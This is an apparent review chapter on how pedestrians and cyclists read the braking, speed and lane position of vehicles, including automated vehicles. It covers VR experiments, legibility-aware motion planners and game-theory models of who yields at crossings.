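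### Why faster cars seem to leave more time

When a fast car and a slow car are both four seconds away, more pedestrians cross in front of the fast one. Speed would make no difference if pedestrians judged time to arrival accurately and relied on nothing else. But the faster car is further away, and Crosato and colleagues attribute the difference to people relying more on distance than on time.

It also looks less urgent. The table compares two cars that are both four seconds away, each 1.8 metres wide.

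| | Car at 30 km/h | Car at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 33 m | 56 m |
| Angle it fills | 3.1° | 1.9° |
| Growth of that angle | 0.77° per second | 0.46° per second |
| Braking needed to stop at the pedestrian | 1.0 m/s² | 1.7 m/s² |

The faster car looks smaller and grows more slowly. Crosato and colleagues cite evidence that pedestrians use how fast the angle grows as an important cue that a car is coming. A pedestrian who relies on this rate instead of the full ratio will feel safer in front of the faster car, even though that car needs to brake harder if she has misjudged the gap.

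Petzoldt (2014) investigated whether people accept less time in front of faster cars or just believe that they have more. In two experiments with video clips of approaching vehicles, participants either decided whether to cross or estimated when the vehicle would arrive. They accepted shorter time gaps at higher speeds and gave shorter arrival-time estimates for slower vehicles. When Petzoldt replaced the true times with people's own estimates, the effect of speed disappeared in one experiment and shrank substantially in the other. So people mostly seem to want the same time margin at every speed but misjudge how much they have.

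The error does not affect everyone equally. Crosato and colleagues report that older people rely more on distance, while children have trouble detecting vehicles that approach at high speed. Older participants in Petzoldt's experiments wanted larger gaps, which would protect them against some of their misjudgements. A gap that an AV's planner classifies as too short may still look long enough to a person waiting at the kerb.

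### Whether the braking is enough

Once a car begins to brake, its time to arrival no longer settles the matter, because the pedestrian needs to know whether it will stop before it reaches her. The rate at which τ changes contains the answer. Each second, the distance shrinks by v and the speed drops by the deceleration, a. Differentiating Z/v gives:

rate of change of τ = −1 + aZ/v²

At constant speed a is zero, and τ falls by one second every second. A car that brakes steadily needs v²/2a metres to stop. If that is exactly the distance to the pedestrian, aZ/v² equals one half and τ changes at a rate of −0.5. A rate above −0.5 means the car will stop short of her if it keeps braking as it is. A rate below −0.5 means it will reach her unless it brakes harder.

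The next table applies the formula to a car 40 metres away at 50 km/h.

| Deceleration | Rate of change of τ at first | One second later | Result if the braking stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | −1 | Passes at 50 km/h |
| 1.5 m/s² | −0.69 | −0.74 | Reaches the pedestrian at 31 km/h |
| 2.4 m/s² | −0.50 | −0.50 | Stops just at the pedestrian |
| 3.5 m/s² | −0.27 | −0.10 | Stops 12 m short |

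The braking in the two middle rows differs by less than 1 m/s², but with the weaker braking the car would hit her. The two cases become easier to tell apart over time, because the rate moves further from −0.5 when the braking is too weak and stays constant when it is just enough. With the strongest braking, the rate reaches zero after 1.3 seconds, when the car is 25 metres away and still doing 34 km/h. From then on, its time to arrival grows even though the car is still coming closer.

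The value of −0.5 follows from geometry, which does not prove that people use it. People seem to be poor at seeing deceleration directly. Sripada, Bazilinskyy and de Winter (2021), in *Automated vehicles that communicate implicitly*, review research suggesting that people infer deceleration by comparing an object's speed at different moments. In one of the reviewed studies, by Schmidt and colleagues, most participants could tell that a car was braking when it was close and travelling at 15 km/h, but most could not when it was further away and travelling at 40 km/h.

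People may therefore use different signs at different distances. Crosato and colleagues cite work suggesting that people rely on the car's apparent size and growth while it is far off, and on τ when a collision is near. Tzigieras (2025) modelled pedestrians' beliefs about whether a car would stop. A model based only on the car's observed movement matched average beliefs fairly well, but did poorly when the car kept a constant speed. Tzigieras similarly suggests that people rely on what they know about such situations while the car is far away, and that braking matters more as it approaches. On this account, people also expect the driver to do what is best for the driver, much as the principle of rational action would predict.

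### Early, late and hesitant braking

When a car starts braking matters at least as much as how hard it brakes. Crosato and colleagues report that pedestrians felt comfortable and set off quickly when a car braked early and lightly, but backed away when it braked harshly. Sripada and colleagues describe an experiment by Dietrich and colleagues in which braking early and hard led people to start crossing sooner. Both findings favour early braking, but they conflict on how hard the car should brake.

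The stopping formula shows why braking early helps. At 50 km/h, a car 60 metres away needs to brake at only 1.6 m/s² to stop at the pedestrian, while a car 20 metres away needs a harsh 4.8 m/s². But people tend not to notice gentle braking from far away, so braking as early as possible does not guarantee that the pedestrian will understand sooner.

A car's nose dips when it brakes, which gives pedestrians another clue. Crosato and colleagues report that a strong dip helped pedestrians understand the car's intentions sooner. Dietrich and colleagues tried removing the dip, exaggerating it, and making it come before the braking. Participants generally disliked all three and said they expected the dip to match the deceleration. The natural dip is useful because it accompanies real braking, and people seem to notice when the two don't match.

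Very slow movement is harder to interpret. A car creeping along at 5 km/h, four metres from the pedestrian, has a time to arrival of 2.9 seconds, the same as the car 40 metres away at 50 km/h. The slow car could stop in well under a metre, so the danger is much smaller, but the pedestrian can't easily tell whether it is finishing a stop or about to move off. Crosato and colleagues report that cars that gave way while approaching slowly could be hard to understand. Earlier studies cited by Lee and colleagues found that cues such as inching forward were more important than gestures at junctions. Other road users may therefore think that a driver who keeps rolling to save a little time intends to go first.

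A complete stop removes most of this doubt, especially if the car leaves some room. In the braking example, the extra 12 metres come from braking harder than necessary, and the pedestrian can see the benefit well before the car stops. Drivers appear to leave less room where a rule already decides who goes first. Lee and Domeyer summarise an experiment in which Yang and colleagues linked a driving simulator to a pedestrian simulator. Drivers braked harder at zebra crossings than at unmarked ones, and vehicle and pedestrian came closer together.

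### Position in the lane

If a car moves sideways towards a pedestrian, she could see it as a threat and a warning to stay back. She could also see it as an invitation to cross, reasoning that a car that was going to pass her should leave her some room, so one that comes closer must be going to stop.

Drivers' own habits support the second reading. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, drivers moved towards pedestrians when they were giving way and away from them when they were not. Sripada and colleagues describe a field study in which Fuest and colleagues asked drivers to show pedestrians, through their driving, that they were not going to stop. Most moved about half a metre away within the lane.

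Sripada and colleagues tested whether pedestrians read the movement in the same way. They showed animated clips of an approaching car to 1,104 people online and asked them to hold down a key while they felt safe to cross. The car kept to the middle of its lane or moved 0.4, 0.8 or 1.2 metres to one side. For half the participants, moving towards them meant the car would stop and moving away meant it would not. For the other half, the meanings were reversed.

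People felt safe more often when a stopping car moved sideways towards them than when it kept to the middle, and larger movements had a greater effect. They also rated the movement towards them as more intuitive. When the car was not going to stop, sideways movement made little difference to how safe they felt, which suggests that it works better as an invitation than as a warning.

However, few people would understand the signal without help. When asked afterwards why the car had steered to one side, about a third of participants gave the correct explanation, and 10% put it down to a technical fault or a problem with the driver. In an earlier pilot that used the same clips but did not ask after each one how intuitive the car's behaviour was, only 7% understood the signal, and 23% thought the car was reacting to a pedestrian. The movement evidently affected people who could not say what it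 meant, so asking pedestrians which cues they use will miss some cues.

In the same clips, people rated a stopping car as more intuitive when its right indicator was on, although the indicator was just as likely to be on when the car was not going to stop. Sripada and colleagues suggest that the indicator reminded people of a driver pulling over to park. An indicator signals a change of direction, but people may also infer the reason for the change and expect the car to slow down.

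### How an encounter develops

Each cue is useful for only part of an encounter. When a car gives way, pedestrians tend to cross either early, while the gap is still large, or late, when the car has nearly stopped. Crosato and colleagues attribute the lull in between to conflicting cues. The car is getting closer, which suggests danger, but it is also slowing down, which suggests safety.

Drivers also have to work out what pedestrians will do. In *Head movements predict pedestrian crossing decisions earlier than walking speed*, Theisen, Bergen and colleagues (2025) studied this in virtual reality, using a treadmill that let people walk in any direction. Head movements were the clearest sign of a pedestrian's intention at the beginning of an encounter, and walking speed became informative later. A driver who watches a pedestrian's head will therefore learn of her decision sooner than one who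 waits for her pace to change.

Real encounters also become more one-sided as they progress. Lee and Domeyer describe how Pipkorn and colleagues analysed movement, gaze and waving in American traffic with a hidden Markov model, which infers the unseen stages of a process from observable behaviour. In 60% of encounters, the driver and pedestrian exchanged cues, usually at the beginning, but later only one of them was still giving any. Two-way exchanges between people who were moving were least common at zebra crossings and stop signs, where the road layout already made clear who should wait.

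Lee and Domeyer conclude from several such studies that people begin with movement and add more explicit signals as they get closer. This fits the finding that gestures were rare in Leeds, Munich and Athens, since most encounters would be over before anyone needed to wave. *Interdependence in Vehicle-Pedestrian Encounters and its Implications for Vehicle Automation* also describes eye contact and waving as less common than movement and position, though perhaps the most noticeable forms of communication on the road.

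The tracks of drivers and cyclists at a junction in Braunschweig, Germany, show the change over time. Zhang, Dotzauer and Schießl (2022), in *Analysis of Implicit Communication of Motorists and Cyclists in Intersection*, studied 206 close encounters between drivers turning right and cyclists going straight on. Both had a green light, but the cyclists had priority. They calculated who would arrive first, and by how many seconds, if both kept their speed and path.

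Before the stop line, the driver was generally set to arrive first, whether or not they later gave way. In half the encounters, the driver was ahead of the cyclist but gave up the lead and let the cyclist go first. In another 36%, the driver was level with or behind the cyclist and waited. In the remaining 14%, the driver went first although they should have given way. These drivers kept a lead of about a second or more almost throughout and varied their speed less than drivers who gave way. A cyclist could read the steady speed as a refusal to give way, but only after passing the point where most drivers would have begun to lose their lead.

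Drivers who gave way when they were ahead of the cyclist took a median of 13.5 seconds to get through the junction, compared with 9.2 seconds for those who were level or behind. Cyclists got through slightly faster when a driver ahead gave way than when a driver behind did. The video's resolution was too low to show whether anyone waved, so these results cover only what people did with their vehicles.

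Drivers read a cyclist's body as well as the path of the bicycle. In a study by Mohammadi and colleagues that Lee and Domeyer summarise, a cyclist's glances and pedalling influenced whether drivers gave way at a junction in Sweden. Professional drivers gave way less often than others.

On motorways, people have fewer bodily cues to read. The drivers in Felbel and colleagues' German study relied mainly on movement and context, and how much each kind of cue mattered varied between situations such as overtaking, slow traffic and slip roads. A car drifting towards the edge of its lane can signal a lane change before its indicator comes on, but only if the surrounding traffic gives its driver a reason to move over.

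### Differences between countries

People in different countries appear to rely mainly on movement for information. Horns and gestures were rare in all three cities that Lee and colleagues visited. In Sripada and colleagues' experiment, participants from Venezuela, the United States and India all felt safer the further a stopping car moved towards them, although only 42 Americans and 25 Indians saw that version. These participants watched the same animated road, so the result is weak evidence of how they behave in their own traffic.

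Observed behaviour differed more. At the Leeds junction, 85% of pedestrians slowed or stopped before crossing, compared with 78% at the Munich junction and 56% in Athens. In Athens, 84% kept up their pace while crossing, twice the share in Leeds and four times the share at the Munich junction. These differences may not be national, because the junctions also had different layouts and different people. The Leeds junction was beside a university, and observers judged 83% of its pedestrians to be between 18 and 30, whereas most in Athens were middle-aged.

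In the questionnaire, only about 20% of respondents in Munich said they had used no information from the driver, compared with roughly half in the other two cities. But just 14 people answered in Munich, too few to show that Germans pay more attention to drivers.

Local habits could change the meaning of a movement even if people everywhere reason in the same way. In the observer model, a guess depends on the evidence and on how likely each goal seemed beforehand. Suppose a slight slowing is four times as likely from a car that will stop as from one that won't. A pedestrian who sees this slowing at Munich's zebra crossing, where 55% of drivers stopped, should put the chance of a stop at 83%. At the places where only 10% stopped, the same slowing should raise her estimate to 31%. Someone who moves between cities with different habits would need to learn new starting probabilities, and so would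 an AV's software.

Written rules do not fully determine these habits. At German junctions without signs or signals, a vehicle coming from the right has priority. Lee and Domeyer report that Zhang and Theisen found cyclists more likely than drivers to disregard the rule. Both were more likely to give up their priority when they were turning right, when they arrived later, and when the other person was already near the middle of the road.

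## How a vehicle can drive so that its intent is clear

A car that is going to give way can slow down in many ways, and a pedestrian can recognise some of them much sooner than others. Choosing among them is a legibility problem like the robot arm's choice of path to one of two bottles, but here the observer has to distinguish two outcomes, stopping and driving on, rather than two places. Yammanuru and colleagues describe an extension of the method that is closer to the car's problem, in which a robot shows whether it will pass an oncoming person on the left or right, and replans at every time step.

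A car follows the same lane whether it stops or drives on, so a pedestrian has to judge its intent mostly from its speed. Braking wastes time if the car means to drive on, so the more time it loses by braking, the surer the pedestrian can be that it means to stop.

The planner uses the car's distance, speed and acceleration, the place where the pedestrian would cross, and an estimate of whether she wants to cross. From these it calculates a speed for each moment of the approach. An ordinary planner searches for the speeds that best combine safety, comfort and a short journey. A planner that allows for the pedestrian's guess about what the car will do also calculates how those speeds will affect her decision whether to cross.

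### Three ways to stop

Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h is 60 metres from a pedestrian waiting at a crossing, and its software has decided to let her cross. The car could stop at the crossing by braking steadily at 1.6 m/s², by holding its speed for two seconds and then braking at 3.0 m/s², or by braking at 3.0 m/s² for two seconds and then easing off to 0.8 m/s².

The table compares the three, assuming that the pedestrian needs four seconds to get clear of the car's path and that the car then accelerates at 1 m/s² back to 50 km/h. Delays are relative to a car that never slowed down.

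| | Steady braking | Hold speed, then brake | Brake hard, then ease off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed after 2 s | 38 km/h | 50 km/h | 28 km/h |
| Time to arrival after 2 s | 3.3 s | 2.3 s | 4.8 s |
| Time wasted by then if the car had meant to drive on | 0.6 s | 0 s | 1.7 s |
| Full stop after | 8.6 s | 6.6 s | 11.7 s |
| Car's delay if she waits for the full stop | 15 s | 13 s | 18 s |
| Car's delay if she sets off after 2.5 s | 6 s | – | 6 s |

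If the pedestrian always waited for a full stop, the car would do best to brake late, because it would reach a standstill soonest. A planner that ignored her reaction could therefore settle on the approach that tells her least. For the first two seconds, a car that holds its speed looks exactly like one that is going to drive on. (The table has no second delay for this car because she would have seen only half a second of braking.)

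Hard braking at the start delays the car three seconds more than steady braking if she waits anyway. But if it leads her to set off after two and a half seconds, the car never has to stop. When she is clear, the car is still 11 metres away and moving at 15 km/h, and its total delay is about six seconds.

The steadily braking car would lose about the same time if she set off just as early, so the whole saving comes from her decision to go early. But that car would be less than four metres from her as she got clear, and it would have given her less reason to go. With a pedestrian who would have waited for the steadily braking car to stop, the early signal saves nine seconds if it persuades her to go and loses three if it doesn't. It saves time on average if it persuades more than about one such pedestrian in four.

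*Models of Human Decision-Making as Tools for Estimating and Optimizing Impacts* (Markkula, Romano and colleagues, 2018) reports an even larger saving in a computer simulation. The simulated pedestrian gathers noisy evidence about whether she can get across before the car arrives and whether the car is letting her go first. In one case, a car at 50 km/h was 4.5 seconds away when she stepped up to a zebra crossing. The car lost about 12 seconds when it braked just hard enough to stop at the crossing, but almost no time when it braked 0.5 m/s² harder.

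Such a small change can matter because braking that is barely enough looks much like braking that is slightly too weak. Evidence that the car will stop builds up slowly, and meanwhile the car gets too close for her to risk crossing ahead of it. The model also reproduced a test-track result by Schneemann and Gohl, in which 20% of pedestrians waited for the car to stop completely. But Markkula and colleagues adjusted the model by hand to match findings like this one and had not yet validated it, so the 12 seconds illustrate the mechanism and don't predict what would happen on a real street.

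### A planner that predicts the pedestrian's reaction

Amann, Probst and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Behavior Planning for Implicit Communication using a Probabilistic Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction Model*, built a planner that decides for itself how strongly to signal. It relies on a formula for the probability that a pedestrian who looks at the car will decide to cross. The formula uses the car's time to arrival, τ, and the rate at which τ is changing, written here as r:

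P(cross) = 0.63 × Φ(τ) + 0.37 × Ψ(r)

Φ(τ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−1.2(τ − 5)))

Ψ(r) = 1 / (1 + exp(−1.7(r − 0.5)))

Φ and Ψ each rise smoothly from 0 to 1. Φ represents the size of the gap and reaches one half when the car is five seconds away. Ψ represents signs of yielding and reaches one half only when τ is growing by half a second per second. When a car brakes just enough to stop at the pedestrian, τ shrinks by half a second per second, and Ψ is only 0.15. The researchers chose the numbers to approximate the results of earlier experiments with people.

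For the three approaches in the table, the formula gives the probability that the pedestrian will decide to cross if she looks at the car after two seconds: 5% when the car has held its speed, 13% when it has braked steadily, and 52% when it has braked hard.

The model assumes that she looks once a second and decides afresh each time. The probability that she is still waiting is the product of her probabilities of declining at each look so far. A signal therefore has to last, because she may miss a change of speed that is over within a fraction of a second.

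The planner first generates many candidate approaches to the crossing. It picks a point on the road and a time for the car to reach it, then calculates the smoothest way to get there on time. It repeats this for points a metre apart and times 0.2 seconds apart, up to ten seconds ahead, and discards any candidate the car could not physically follow. For each remaining candidate, it plans the rest of the drive to the crossing and predicts when the pedestrian will cross.

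It then chooses the candidate with the lowest joint cost. Jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, raises the cost because it makes the ride uncomfortable, and the pedestrian's expected wait raises it too. Progress by the car or the pedestrian lowers the cost, with the pedestrian's progress weighted by the probability that she has crossed. The cost doesn't reward legibility for its own sake, so the planner signals only when a clearer signal would get the pedestrian across soon enough to justify the discomfort and lost time. This also keeps it from exaggerating without limit, which Dragan and Srinivasa's planner could do until they capped the cost of its path.

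Amann and colleagues illustrate this with a car travelling at 36 km/h towards a pedestrian 30, 40 or 90 metres away:

| Starting distance | Time to arrival | What the planner chose |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 3 s | To hold its speed and go first |
| 40 m | 4 s | To brake until its time to arrival was growing, and let her cross |
| 90 m | 9 s | To speed up slightly, because she would have crossed already |

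At 30 metres, braking hard for a short time was the worst option, because it delayed and jolted the passengers without making the pedestrian much more likely to cross. Braking steadily to a stop was not worthwhile either, because she would have taken too long to be convinced that the car was stopping. Holding speed made it fairly clear that the car was not stopping, and she could cross as soon as it had passed.

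Across many combinations of speed and distance, the planner gave no sign of yielding when the gap was about three seconds. It signalled most strongly at somewhat larger gaps, where letting the pedestrian cross was worthwhile but she probably would not cross without encouragement. The signal weakened as the gap grew further, and disappeared when the gap was large enough for her to cross without encouragement. If she did not cross when the gap was large, the planner would begin to signal as the car came closer.

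This pattern resembles the one in Dragan and Srinivasa's work, where a robot exaggerates its movements most when its possible goals are hard to tell apart. But the distance at which the car starts giving way depends on how the designer weighs the pedestrian's waiting time against the passengers' comfort and time. If the designer gave the pedestrian's waiting time more weight, the car would presumably stop for her even when it was closer.

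Amann and colleagues tested the planner only in simulation, and the pedestrian's reactions came from the same formula that the planner used to predict them. The tests show that the planner behaves sensibly if people react as the formula predicts. The researchers call the results preliminary and intend to test the planner with real people under controlled conditions.

They also point out that the formula gives a pedestrian who has just refused a gap the same chance of accepting the next equally good one as a pedestrian who has just arrived. Over several looks, this can lead to a good deal of misplaced confidence. At a 13% chance per look, the formula predicts that half of all pedestrians will have set off after five looks, but some of those still waiting may be cautious people who will not move until the car has stopped.

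### Experiments with braking

Most of the evidence on designed braking comes from virtual reality, where researchers can repeat the same approach exactly and safely. In *Deceleration parameters as implicit communication signals for pedestrians’ crossing decisions* (Tian, Tzigieras and colleagues, 2023), 30 people crossed a one-lane road in a simulator in Leeds that projects the street onto walls and the floor. A driverless car approached at 25, 40 or 55 km/h from three or six seconds away. It braked from the start, braked late, or kept its speed. At 55 km/h and six seconds away, for instance, the early-braking car slowed at 1.3 m/s² throughout, while the late-braking car held its speed for 3.4 seconds and then slowed at 3.1 m/s².

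Over 1,080 trials, people crossed earlier when the car braked early. In a second task, they watched part of an approach and said whether the car was stopping or passing. They also recognised early braking more accurately. These judgements generally matched their crossing decisions, which suggests that people estimate what a car will do before they step out. But when the gap was long, the car's speed affected the judgements and the decisions in opposite ways. People may not need to know whether a car will stop if they can get across first.

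Researchers in Munich also favoured early braking in *How Should an Automated Vehicle Communicate Its Intention to a Pedestrian?* Participants watched an AV approach in virtual reality and pressed a button when they understood what it intended.

These results support an early signal but don't settle how strong it should be. In Tian and colleagues' experiment, as in many others, the car that braked early also braked more gently than the one that braked late. *Digital twin in virtual reality for human-vehicle interactions* (2023) describes a similar comparison between cars that stop from 30 km/h at either 0.9 or 1.8 m/s². The gentler one has to start braking about 39 metres from its stopping point and the harsher one about 19. If people prefer the gentler stop, they may like its gentleness or the extra warning. Martín Serrano, Izquierdo and colleagues used a similar pair of manoeuvres with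 both a real and a virtual car in *Behavioural gap assessment of human-vehicle interaction in real and virtual reality-based scenarios* (2024).

The worked example and the 2025 planner both depend on braking early and harder than necessary. The experiment by Dietrich and colleagues, in which early, hard braking led people to set off sooner, comes closer to testing this. An experiment would have to vary timing and strength separately to show how much each contributes.

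Movement also seems to matter more than how the vehicle looks. Lyu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Not all explicit cues help communicate*, showed 61 people videos of a car that either drove on at 50 km/h or braked at 2.8 m/s² and stopped four metres away. In some videos the car had a visible driver, a label identifying it as automated, roof sensors or a display. Whether the car braked influenced when people decided to cross far more than any of these features did. The label and roof sensors had no significant effect on decisions, although people looked longer at the car when it had them.

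### Stopping further back, dipping the nose and moving sideways

The AV company Motional has released a set of virtual-reality scenes that researchers can use to test how a car could exaggerate its stop. In *nuReality* (2022), a driverless minivan approaches a junction where nothing obliges it to stop. In the normal version, it brakes as human drivers do. In one variation, it starts braking ten metres earlier and its peak braking is 10% harder. In another, it stops five metres further from the pedestrian. In a third, its nose dips by an inch and its tail rises by an inch as it stops. The designers took the exaggerated braking from the principles of animation. *nuReality* reports no results from the scenes.

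A car travelling at 50 km/h, 60 metres from a crossing, needs to brake at 1.75 m/s² to stop five metres short of it, instead of 1.6 m/s² to stop right at it. Passengers would hardly notice the difference, and at first the pedestrian wouldn't either. By the time the car is ten metres from her, though, it has slowed to 15 km/h and its time to arrival has stopped falling. A car that is going to stop right at the crossing is still doing 20 km/h at that point, and its time to arrival is still falling by half a second every second. Stopping short therefore takes little extra braking, but it mainly helps pedestrians who are still waiting when the car gets close.

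A dip of the nose is also easy to produce because it need not change the car's speed, so a car could dip its nose without really braking. Participants in Dietrich and colleagues' experiment disliked dips that did not match the deceleration, so an artificial dip probably works best when it slightly amplifies the dip from real braking.

Sideways movement is better supported by evidence than either of these cues. Sripada and colleagues found that people felt safer when a stopping car moved sideways towards them. This movement adds no time, but the car needs enough room in its lane, and a pedestrian who misses the braking might see only a car coming closer.

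### When a slow approach confuses people

An AV that drives slowly can still be misunderstood. Tian and colleagues found that people tended to take low speed as a sign of yielding even when the car was not going to yield. A cautious AV that creeps towards a crossing and then drives through could lead someone to step into the road.

A gentle stop can confuse pedestrians even when the car is giving way. Lee, Rhee and colleagues (2020), in *Gentlemen on the Road*, had 37 people in Seoul cross virtual streets in front of AVs that went no faster than 19 km/h. Some AVs braked firmly and stopped well back, while others slowed gradually and stopped closer. In interviews, people said the gradual stop made it harder to decide whether the vehicle was yielding and whether they could cross safely. With large vehicles, they took an average of 9.7 seconds to get across when the stop was gradual and 8.5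 seconds when it was firm. With medium-sized vehicles, the averages were almost the same (9.1 and 9.0 seconds). Individual crossings varied by several seconds, so the interviews are stronger evidence of confusion than the timings.

In *Hacking Nonverbal Communication Between Pedestrians and Vehicles in Virtual Reality*, Schmidt, Terwilliger and colleagues (2019) tried to confuse people. They programmed 15 approaches and had 22 people respond to each. In one, a car stood six metres from the crossing point. When the participant looked at it or came near the kerb, it lurched forward to 3 km/h and stopped again.

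Some participants thought the car had lurched in reaction to them, and found this annoying or even intimidating. Others thought it had started because it hadn't noticed them, then braked because it now had. One of these reported high trust in the car because it braked immediately "when it saw me". The same half-second of movement made some people trust the car less and others more. An AV that edges forward because its software is revising a plan could easily produce this effect by accident.

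Slow movement was less of a problem when people had seen the car brake first. In two of the approaches, the car slowed from 20 to 3 km/h in three seconds and kept rolling. Most people recognised that it was slowing, and they trusted it more than the cars designed to confuse them. A car that instead sped up from 1 to 15 km/h surprised twice as many people as cars that held 15 km/h or slowed to it, and several participants said its slow start had confused them.

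The experiment cannot show how often such confusion would keep people on the kerb, because Schmidt and colleagues told participants to behave as if they were in a hurry, and most crossed in front of the car even when they mistrusted it.

### The cost of a clear signal

Signaling early by braking harder makes the ride less comfortable for passengers. At 3.0 m/s², they feel a forward pull of almost a third of their weight, nearly twice as much as with steady braking in the worked example. They may also see no reason for it, because the car would have stopped in time anyway. A planner can reduce the discomfort by increasing the braking smoothly, but the more gradual the increase, the later the pedestrian will notice.

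Drivers behind the car also have to react to the harder braking, perhaps without being able to see the pedestrian. Crosato and colleagues warn that cautious but unnecessary stops at junctions could lead to rear-end crashes. An AV with another car close behind it may have to choose a weaker signal or let the pedestrian wait. Markkula and colleagues also question whether an AV should yield at all to a pedestrian who appears when the car is already close, even though the extra braking would help most then.

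Easing off the brakes can also mislead the pedestrian. When the car in the worked example reduces its braking from 3.0 to 0.8 m/s², it is still going to stop, but its time to arrival starts to fall again. In the 2025 planner's formula, the probability that the pedestrian decides to cross drops at that moment from 52% to 34%. If she has not set off by then, she may think the car is no longer going to stop. The planner could instead keep the car braking hard and stop it far short of her, but this would lengthen the delay and might make her wonder why it had stopped.

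Other people nearby see the signal too. A second pedestrian further along the kerb may think the car is braking for her and step out just as it starts to accelerate behind the first. On a wider road, a pedestrian who crosses because the car has yielded still has to cross the next lane, where another driver may not intend to stop. A drift towards the kerb could suggest to a driver behind that the AV is pulling over. Drivers have reason to read sideways movement this way. Britten, Jung and Schmitt used a virtual-reality simulator with 14 participants to test four movements by which an AV could signal a lane change.

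Planners barely account for this so far. The one by Amann and colleagues considers a single pedestrian crossing at a right angle to the car, and the researchers leave models of other road users, such as human drivers, to future work. Yammanuru and colleagues' method of weighting several observers could in principle balance the pedestrian's need for a strong signal against the following driver's need for a gentle one, but the designer would still have to decide how much weight to give each.

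## Deciding who goes first when both sides react

The planner by Amann and colleagues predicts how a pedestrian will react to a car, but the car then has to react to her as well. Each side's best move depends on a prediction of what the other will do, and acting on that prediction can make it wrong. When the car slows, she may step forward, which gives it a reason to keep slowing. She may also step back to be polite, then change her mind just as the car speeds up again.

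A signal can also cause the action it suggests. Slowing suggests that the car will stop, and if a pedestrian steps into the road for that reason, the car has to stop.

### The game of chicken

Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, treats this kind of conflict as a game of chicken. In the classic version, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Now suppose a car and a pedestrian reach a crossing point together and neither has priority. Each must go or wait without knowing what the other will do. The table gives illustrative results, with 0 meaning no loss.

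| | Car goes | Car waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Pedestrian goes** | −1,000 for each | Pedestrian 0, car −2 |
| **Pedestrian waits** | Pedestrian −2, car 0 | −4 for each |

If both wait, both lose more than by yielding, because they have lost time and still have to settle who goes.

The outcome is stable if the car goes and the pedestrian waits, or if the pedestrian goes and the car waits, because neither would gain by switching alone. Game theorists call such an outcome a Nash equilibrium. But nothing in the table favours one equilibrium over the other, so the two sides may not settle on the same one.

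In a third equilibrium, each side chooses at random. Let p be the probability that the other side goes:

result of going = −1,000p

result of waiting = −2p − 4(1 − p)

The two are equal when p = 4/1,002, or about 0.4%. If both sides go with that probability, they both wait in 99.2% of encounters and collide in about one in 63,000. Each side's expected result is almost −4, twice as bad as yielding.

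A driver interviewed for Yang, Chang and colleagues' *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) described meeting Waymo cars at hilly junctions in San Francisco, where both vehicles stopped and "stared at each other for up to 30 seconds". The driver usually went first in the end.

A believable early signal from either side prevents the standoff. If the car brakes early enough to convince the pedestrian that it will wait, she can go, and she gets 0 while the car gets −2. The result is the same if she steps off the kerb first and the car detects it in time. If the car clearly holds its speed, she waits and the car gets 0. Each side would prefer to go first, but yielding is still better than the standoff.

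However, a signal that the car will yield has to be much more convincing than a signal that it will go. By the equations above, the pedestrian should go only if she is more than 99.6% sure that the car will wait. A real collision would be far worse than the table assumes, so the real threshold is even higher. This may be partly why some people wait until a car has completely stopped.

If everyone knows that a car always yields, p is zero and the pedestrian goes every time. The car loses only 2 in one such encounter, which is better than a standoff. But it loses 60 if thirty pedestrians cross in a row, and if they keep coming it may never get through. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem.

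### What happens if cars always stop

The urban researcher Adam Millard-Ball applied the game to whole cities in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016). He argues that pedestrians today nearly always yield to cars, even where they have the right of way, because they have far more to lose and the driver might be drunk or distracted. An AV is never drunk or distracted, and its software obeys the law, so pedestrians could cross in front of it "with impunity" as long as it has room to brake.

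The numbers in the table show how a small change in reliability could change behaviour. A pedestrian should wait if she thinks one driver in 100 will fail to stop, but go if she thinks only one AV in 1,000 will.

Millard-Ball expects AVs to be slow in dense city centres as a result, so people may walk or cycle instead. UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars* quotes his comparison with "driving down a street filled with unaccompanied five-year-old children". He adds that AVs could also take advantage of one another by cutting in front of AVs that are sure to brake. Cities could respond with fences and stricter jaywalking enforcement, or give pedestrians more street space.

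This is a formal thought experiment and has not been tested on streets. It requires pedestrians to trust an AV's sensors with their lives. They must also recognise the AV, which most cyclists in Berge and colleagues' study did not do unprompted. As robotaxis become familiar, more people will presumably recognise AVs.

### A small chance of not yielding

*When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and Markkula, 2018) proposes a way to keep an AV from always losing. Its model, Sequential Chicken, replaces the single choice with a series of choices as a car and a pedestrian approach the same point. On each turn, each moves either one square (slow) or two (fast). If they arrive together, both receive a crash penalty. Otherwise, each is penalized only for lost time.

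With y squares left for the car and x for the pedestrian, the value v of the position is the equilibrium value of a small game:

| | Pedestrian slow | Pedestrian fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Car slow** | v(y − 1, x − 1) | v(y − 1, x − 2) |
| **Car fast** | v(y − 2, x − 1) | v(y − 2, x − 2) |

A computer can solve the game backwards from the crossing point, where the results are known. In the solution, each side is unlikely to yield at first, but its probability of yielding on each turn rises towards one half as they get closer. Once only one side slows, the other goes first at full speed.

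Fox and colleagues found that if a vehicle and a pedestrian signal intent only through their positions, the best strategies for both must allow some chance that neither yields and they collide. Without that chance, the pedestrian would have no reason to yield. Fox and colleagues suggest that other signals could reduce the chance of a collision.

A milder threat can replace the collision, but the car then has to act on it more often. In the single-round game, the car has to go with a probability of at least 4/(C + 2) to make waiting worthwhile for the pedestrian, where C is what she loses if both go. That minimum is 0.4% when C is 1,000, 3.9% when it is 100, and 33% when it is 10. Camara and Fox (2022) discuss this trade-off in *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust*. They reject deliberate collisions as unethical and consider alternatives such as sounding the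 horn, spraying water at people who block the car, or coming close enough to make them uncomfortable.

Laboratory estimates of how much time people would give up to avoid a crash vary widely. Camara and Fox report that when pairs of people walked towards each other in a laboratory, only 11% of their actions departed from the model's best strategy, but the fitted model implied that they treated a crash as about as bad as losing three seconds. In virtual reality, where a simulated car could hit participants, the estimate was close to infinite.

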